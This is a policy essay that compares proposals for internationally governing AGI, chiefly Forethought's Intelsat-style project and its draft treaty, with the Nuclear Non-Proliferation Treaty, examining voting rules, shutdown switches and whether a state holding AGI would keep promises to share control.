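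In this case the United States had a commanding lead in an important technology, promised to give up control later, and did so within a decade. This is a counterexample to the pattern of Article VI. But the United States gave up fairly little by making the promise. Everyone expected its lead to shrink, and it cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, which it had already made by 1973. It also needed other countries' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

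### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI and includes a draft treaty. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with it, and with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

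Countries that stayed outside the project would have to do without their own frontier AI. To remain "in good standing", they could not attack its members, or train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project allowed it. That limit is a thousand times the one in MIRI's draft, though the project could change it.

They would receive paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a share of the profits. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the project's shares for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent. The members would promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and to give them a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. The treaty does not define a fair share. Under its terms, only members could buy the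 most advanced chips.

Countries that lost their good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. The project would decide which countries had lost it, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides which buyers qualify for nuclear exports.

The plan also contains some protection against the United States. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of them to agree. These measures would give the allies something to withhold after AGI existed, which the non-nuclear states never had. But the draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same text, admits in a footnote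 that the United States might plausibly refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the plan, openly acknowledges that it is unequal. He tells American readers that it would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that the United States largely controls. He calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks Washington would not accept less power. His main aim is to prevent any one government from controlling superintelligence alone, and the plan would probably serve that aim better than a purely American project.

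MacAskill describes *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) as work in progress that he does not plan to pursue. He has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, because he now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have a fairly muted effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. Both possibilities would weaken the case for putting all development in one place, though they have little to do with fairness.

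The table sets the proposals beside the NPT and the original Intelsat.

| | What outsiders give up | What they receive | What the leaders promise about themselves | Dated duty to share or end control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear technology | To negotiate disarmament in good faith | None |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Early control of the system (junior members) | Satellite service, profits, technical information | To negotiate permanent terms | Yes, talks from 1969 |
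| Secure Chips Agreement | Unregulated frontier AI | Advanced chips | To follow the same safety rules | None |
| Deterrence among AI powers | Dangerous AI and, for "rogue actors", advanced chips | Possible benefits later | Nothing binding; rivals threaten sabotage | None |
| Intelsat for AGI | Their own frontier AI | Access to models, trade, some profits | To respect sovereignty and agree final terms | Yes, within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
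| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence and large training runs | Safety, use of existing AI | To accept the same ban | None |

### Who could change the terms

Among the AI proposals, only Forethought's plan sets a deadline for final terms. Under its draft treaty, the whole arrangement is interim, and "definitive arrangements" will follow no later than five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI were developed in 2032, for example, the final terms would be due by 2037. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

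The voting rules determine how much the other countries could do with that date. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would have their 10 per cent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to governments and companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, including changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds.

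The next table assumes that governments buy all of the shares on sale and that every country's shares carry votes.

| Countries in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes, just |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

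The United States could therefore run the project day to day and block any change to the treaty. None of its partners could block anything alone, and the eight allies could not do so even together. The countries outside the founding group would together have 33 per cent, just short of the third they would need to stop the founders.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it. This is an important protection for the allies, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

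Another problem is that the draft does not say whether votes are counted as a proportion of all shares or only of those that carry votes. If only voting shares counted and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone. The same could happen at the beginning, before anyone had bought those shares. Counting votes as a proportion of all shares would solve this.

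Each of the five nuclear powers can veto an amendment to the NPT, so Forethought's plan has fewer vetoes, but it protects outsiders less in another way. The five cannot amend the NPT by themselves, because an amendment also needs a majority of all parties and binds only those that ratify it. The nine founders of the AI project could amend their agreement without a vote from any other country, and the draft does not exempt members that disagree.

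They could even use this power to postpone the final terms. If they kept the original date, the United States could still reject every proposal that reduced its share, because the draft does not specify how countries would adopt the final terms or what would happen if they failed to agree. Presumably the interim terms would continue, which would suit the United States because it would keep 52 per cent of the votes. The Intelsat agreements were more specific. They required the United States to call the conference and gave every member a part in the outcome.

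Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to leave the final terms open. The first AGI project might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government, and people could design such a government better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But the note also says that if the project became that powerful, giving power back to others "would be the project's choice".

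Another idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to negotiate earlier. When AI crossed certain thresholds of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for that, and Forethought doubts whether the enforcement and technical details would work. But other governments would be bargaining before the most powerful systems existed, when the United States might still need their chips, money and researchers.

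## What the nuclear record predicts for a holder of AGI

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would promise final terms for AGI by a certain date and keep enough votes to reject any terms it disliked. Most of the other AI proposals set no date, so they depend even more on what the holder will want once it has AGI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the longest test so far of a comparable promise. But it is a single case, so the six patterns drawn from it are not independent pieces of evidence.

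### Six predictions

A holder that promises to share control "when it is safe" will probably keep the promise in form only. The five nuclear-weapon states have treated Article VI this way, affirming it at conferences while refusing every date. An AGI holder would set up a committee on the transition, publish reports and hold talks that committed it to nothing. This need not be cynical, because officials tend to deal first with work that has a deadline. In 1995 governments promised a test-ban treaty by a set date and met the deadline, although they had begun the talks before they made the promise.

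The holder will also give up much of what it has before it gives up its status as the holder. The five nuclear powers scrapped tens of thousands of warheads but kept the ability to destroy an attacker. An AGI holder could similarly donate money, computing time and older models while keeping the newest model and the final say over its use. These gifts might be enormous and do a great deal of good. To judge whether they share control, other governments should ask whether the holder could still act alone afterwards.

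The holder will share most of the benefits by giving access that it can withdraw. Reactor exporters kept some control over their customers through fuel and spare parts. A company that ran AGI in its own data centres would have far more control, since it could cut off a country in seconds and record everything that country asked the system to do. Even MIRI, whose draft treaty would ban superintelligence for everyone, offers access to the supervised computing clusters of the treaty's coalition as a reason to join. That access would benefit a country with few chips, but the coalition could withdraw it.

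Outsiders will lose their leverage once their own concession is permanent, as the non-nuclear-weapon states did when they extended the NPT indefinitely. Forethought lists threats that allies could make while the United States was still building AGI. They could withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or start a joint programme modelled on Airbus. These threats work only while the United States needs something from its allies or fears their competition. A country that has closed its AI laboratories and lost its researchers cannot regain that leverage by repealing a law.

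The danger of spread will always be available as a reason to wait. In 2006 Britain cited nuclear states that did not yet exist when it proposed replacing its submarines, and an AGI holder will have better evidence than that. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks AI systems anyone can download and run, reported that one such model, GLM-5.3, had been tested on security fixes for the Firefox browser. It turned them into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A holder could accurately cite a new result like this every month. The wait could become permanent without the holder ever lying, because true warnings will keep arriving and none of them will show when it should end.

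Finally, if there are several holders, they will tend to cooperate against newcomers before they limit themselves, as Washington and Moscow did when they presented identical drafts of the NPT in 1967. Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the theory of the treaty as a superpower cartel, and Tristan Volpe now recommend an "AI cartel" in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Under their proposal, the leading states and companies would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate chips or built-in digital marks, and would hold non-members to stricter rules.

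Vaynman and Volpe assume that no country gets far ahead for long, since a country with a large enough lead would have no reason to join. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. So this last prediction fits a world with two or three holders, because a single holder would not need partners to keep newcomers out.

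### When the holder keeps its promise

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose a country has promised to hand its AGI over to an international body. Keeping control is worth 10 to it in total. The country counts the risks of handing over control, such as misuse by others, as a loss of 5. If it breaks the promise while other countries can still retaliate, by cutting off its chip supply or attacking its data centres, the penalty is 20. Once AGI has made the country independent of the others, the penalty is only 4, mostly damage to its reputation.

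| | While others can retaliate | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break the promise and keep control | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Keep the promise and hand over control | −5 | −5 |
| Better choice for the holder | Hand over | Keep control |

The country hands over control only if the penalty for refusing exceeds 15, the 10 it would give up plus the 5 it would risk. It would keep a promise that came due early and break the same promise if it came due later, even if its character and aims stayed the same. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about deals between great powers. Once one of them could win a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement, it would no longer have to worry about sanctions or its reputation.

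Fear that AGI will spread makes the holder's promise to hand over control harder to keep. If the holder regarded handing over control as a loss of 12 instead of 5, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 22, and even full retaliation would not be enough to enforce it. A government's warning about dangerous newcomers therefore matters whether or not it is sincere.

A strong conscience could make the holder keep its word after AGI. Breaking the promise would have to trouble it by more than 11, which is more than control is worth to it. Some leaders might feel that strongly, but their successors, who did not make the promise, probably would not.

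Persistent pressure could work better than a one-time penalty. If other countries could impose the penalty of 4 every year until the holder gave in, the total would reach 16 in the fourth year, and a holder that expected this would do better to hand over control at the start. The non-nuclear-weapon states have never put such sustained pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states, which face a few weeks of criticism every five years at the treaty's review conference in New York.

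### An opponent with nuclear weapons

Each of the five has had a nuclear-armed rival for as long as the NPT has existed, but an AGI holder might have no equal. Forethought suggests, in a scenario it calls speculative, that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project might raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. If this happened, the penalty for breaking a promise would be closer to 0 than to 4.

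The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm Russia or China, the holder would have to find and destroy nearly all of that country's weapons on the first attempt, with a plan nobody could test in real conditions. The defender could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could also smuggle small bombs into the holder's cities in advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the first country to develop AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive advantage than supporters of a race assume.

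Fearon is persuasive about invasion, but nuclear weapons are much better at protecting a country's survival than at enforcing a contract. Russia would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war because the United States had missed a deadline for sharing an AI model. His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. Brazil and Kenya promised under the NPT never to acquire them, and keeping that promise would leave them without that protection against an AGI holder.

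### How far ahead anyone is

Beyond a few hundred warheads, a bigger arsenal added little to a nuclear power's security. But a lead in AI might grow by itself, if the leader's AI did the research that produced better AI. A government that expected this would have less reason to share control than the United States had when it shared control of Intelsat, the satellite consortium.

Nobody has shown such a runaway lead yet. On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. It had put the gap at about three months in October 2025, so open models are not steadily catching up.

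Open models trail by more in cyber capabilities, where a lead has obvious military uses. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

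Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the view that the performance gap has effectively closed. On either measure, the United States is far from the position it held in 1946, when every other country was at least three years from having a bomb.

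These figures are a weak guide to the moment when someone builds AGI. They mostly describe models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep its best model to itself. A six-month gap would also matter more if progress sped up. If AI research ran ten times as fast, the leader could make five years of today's progress in that time, and its rivals might never get the chance to catch up.

### Files, customers and companies

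A government that wants to copy a warhead needs uranium or plutonium, and years of work. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief with enough chips could copy and run. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy. In work that Hatz reviews, Ord concludes that key ideas from an AI project would also leak and that rival teams would stay close behind. The ease of copying therefore makes a long monopoly less likely than the nuclear comparison suggests.

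Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied, so a holder could keep a promise to share AGI and still have it. Sharing it could therefore be a smaller sacrifice than disarmament would be for the five nuclear powers. A promise to surrender AGI would be harder to verify than disarmament, because inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium but would have no comparable way to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

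A holder of AGI that released a dangerous model for anyone to download could not take it back, and AISI says such a release creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. The holder therefore has a better reason for caution than the five nuclear powers, which could cut their arsenals in stages and rebuild them if the world became more dangerous.

Nuclear weapons produce no income, whereas AGI could do most of the work in an economy. Control of AGI might therefore be worth much more than 10, which would make the holder more reluctant to give it up. But the holder would also have a commercial reason to sell access to as many customers as possible. Ordinary people in poor countries could get far more from AGI than they got from Article IV, even if their governments had no say over the technology.

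The civilian uses also complicate inspection. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, while inspectors of an AI system might learn its military plans and its companies' secrets. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, is more optimistic. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for how its large computing clusters had spent their time. This seems workable as long as the most powerful AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, but much less so if that changes.

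Governments controlled all the nuclear weapons in 1968, but companies lead the development of AI. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with much more power and could take over the company. That is reassuring mainly for citizens of the company's own country, whose courts and police could hold it to a promise. Foreigners could rely on a promise only as far as that government allowed, because a company that sincerely promised to share AGI with everyone might lose control of it to officials who had made no such promise.

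If the government did not step in, the outcome would depend on rules designed to protect shareholders. Forethought fears that a chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it once the company had AGI. Promises between a company and its board can fail for the same reason as promises between states.

### Whether a successful project should dissolve

The nuclear record also supports the conclusion that a successful AGI project should stay together and keep the technology scarce, whatever its founders had promised. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people forecast in the 1960s, partly because access to the technology was restricted. The five recognized nuclear powers have neglected Article VI, but the world would be much more dangerous if they had ended the inequality by giving other states the bomb.

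The spread of AGI may be more dangerous than the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of misuse by malicious people as low if one American national project controls advanced AI, and high if private companies continue with little regulation. They work at MIRI and strongly oppose a national project on other grounds, so they have no reason to understate its risks.

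Dissolving the project could also restart the race. Everyone would know by then that AGI was possible, and the engineers who had built it would be looking for jobs. MIRI argues similarly that if only the leading country pauses, the country in second place catches up and continues.

Fear of a catastrophe might not prevent the new race, even if the United States and China agree completely about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives one reason mathematically. Suppose an AI disaster would harm both countries equally, whichever of them caused it. Each then faces the same loss whether it moves first or second, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. The benefit of being first still does, so both hurry.

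These arguments are strong reasons not to disband the project or publish its model, but weaker reasons to leave the same people in charge, because control can pass to a wider group while the restrictions stay. The American plan of 1946 would have worked this way, and it would have guarded bomb material more tightly than the NPT does. Nuclear restriction also succeeded while several holders watched one another, so its success is little evidence of how safe one unwatched holder would be. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high under the national project.

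A wider group might decide too slowly in an emergency, and Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over it. If the group included every country important to making chips, fewer outsiders would have leverage over it. The rest of the world would then find it harder to restrain any member, although the members could restrain one another better than a single government could restrain itself.

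A longer lead strengthens the safety argument for a single AGI project but makes its promise to share the technology less believable. If rivals are six months behind, keeping the project closed gives defenders about six months to prepare, which AISI considers valuable in the case of cyberattacks. After that, the technology spreads whatever the holder does. If rivals are ten years behind, the monopoly prevents the spread, but nobody can force the holder to keep its promises.

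The terms of a handover therefore matter before anyone has AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first, so a promise to share it could slow the race, but only if rivals expected the winner to keep that promise.

### Remedies that change the holder's choice

In the worked example, a remedy makes the promise believable if it keeps the penalty for refusing above 15 after the holder has AGI. Several popular remedies leave the penalty far below that.

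A fixed end date makes a breach obvious, which might raise the penalty from 4 to 6. The date would be more effective if the holder's legal authority lapsed then, because the holder could no longer keep the old terms by blocking a new agreement. It would also be more effective before AGI, while others could still retaliate, than five years after. Forethought warns that two powers might race for a stronger position in the next negotiation if they knew their agreement was about to expire. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years and survived, but no signatory could have used that time to dominate the others.

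Voting rules that the holder cannot block would correct a fault of the NPT, which lets each of the five nuclear powers veto amendments. They would also make it clear to other governments when the holder had broken the rules. But a vote restrains the holder only if the holder obeys it, and the five have ignored large majorities at the UN for decades.

Votes would count for more if the voters also had physical control of the model. If the nine founders divided the encrypted model among themselves, as Forethought proposes, any four could keep it locked. A holder that lost a vote would then lose the use of the model as well. The arrangement is weakest when the founders unlock the model to run it, because a member that copied it then would no longer need the others.

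Benefits that the holder delivers in advance do not change its choice, but they reduce how much other countries lose if it breaks its word. A hospital or a power station in Nairobi would still be there after a quarrel with Washington, while access to a model on American servers might not. Barnett and Scher think binding commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible, and suggest softer ones such as setting aside computing power. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, observes that rewards work best when they continue and depend on good behaviour. That is true for a giver that wants influence, but a recipient about to give up its own AI programme should want as much as possible beforehand.

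Shared power to shut down the data centres comes closest to solving the commitment problem, because it lets others retaliate after AGI exists. If a shutdown added 12 to the holder's penalty for breaking its promise, the total would rise from 4 to 16, and the holder would do better to keep the promise.

The switches would have to keep working even if a determined government tried to disable them. That government could surround the buildings with soldiers or secretly build data centres without switches. The countries with access to the switches might also hesitate to use them if their own hospitals and banks depended on the system. Mueller notes that a country's vulnerability reassures its rivals only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to deter it, and that the size of the American AI industry would make this hard to arrange. Brundage suggests that exporters could remotely disable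 chips in countries that broke the rules. To restrain an AGI holder, other countries would need the same power over its chips, which no exporter has offered them.

Forethought considers two stranger ways to raise the penalty for cheating on a deal. Each side could install AI systems that would damage its own interests if it broke the agreement, or the two sides could jointly build an AI-controlled military force to punish whichever one cheated. But each government would have to be certain that the system did what the other side said it did, and a force strong enough to punish a superpower would be dangerous if anyone captured it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of methods could work, but nobody has tested them, and a cautious government would probably refuse to go first.

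The most familiar arrangement is a balance in which two powers develop AI at a similar pace, monitor each other and respond early to small violations. Neither gets far enough ahead for the penalty to fall from 20 to 4. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a version of this balance during the Cold War, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that both sides remained vulnerable. The balance could fail if one power made a secret breakthrough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when one side might break away.

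A balance of power would solve the commitment problem for the United States and China, but not for weaker countries, which the two might well agree to keep weak. Sharing the power to shut AGI down could protect more countries, but only those that held a share of that power.

A future holder would have to accept such limits before it knew it would win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why it could have good reason to do so. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Forethought works through a case in which two powers have even chances, the winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each power values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Even a power that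 put its chance of winning at 90 per cent would do better to accept the split, though above about 92 per cent it would prefer to gamble. A power that agreed to the split and then won would have to give away half of what it held to keep the agreement.
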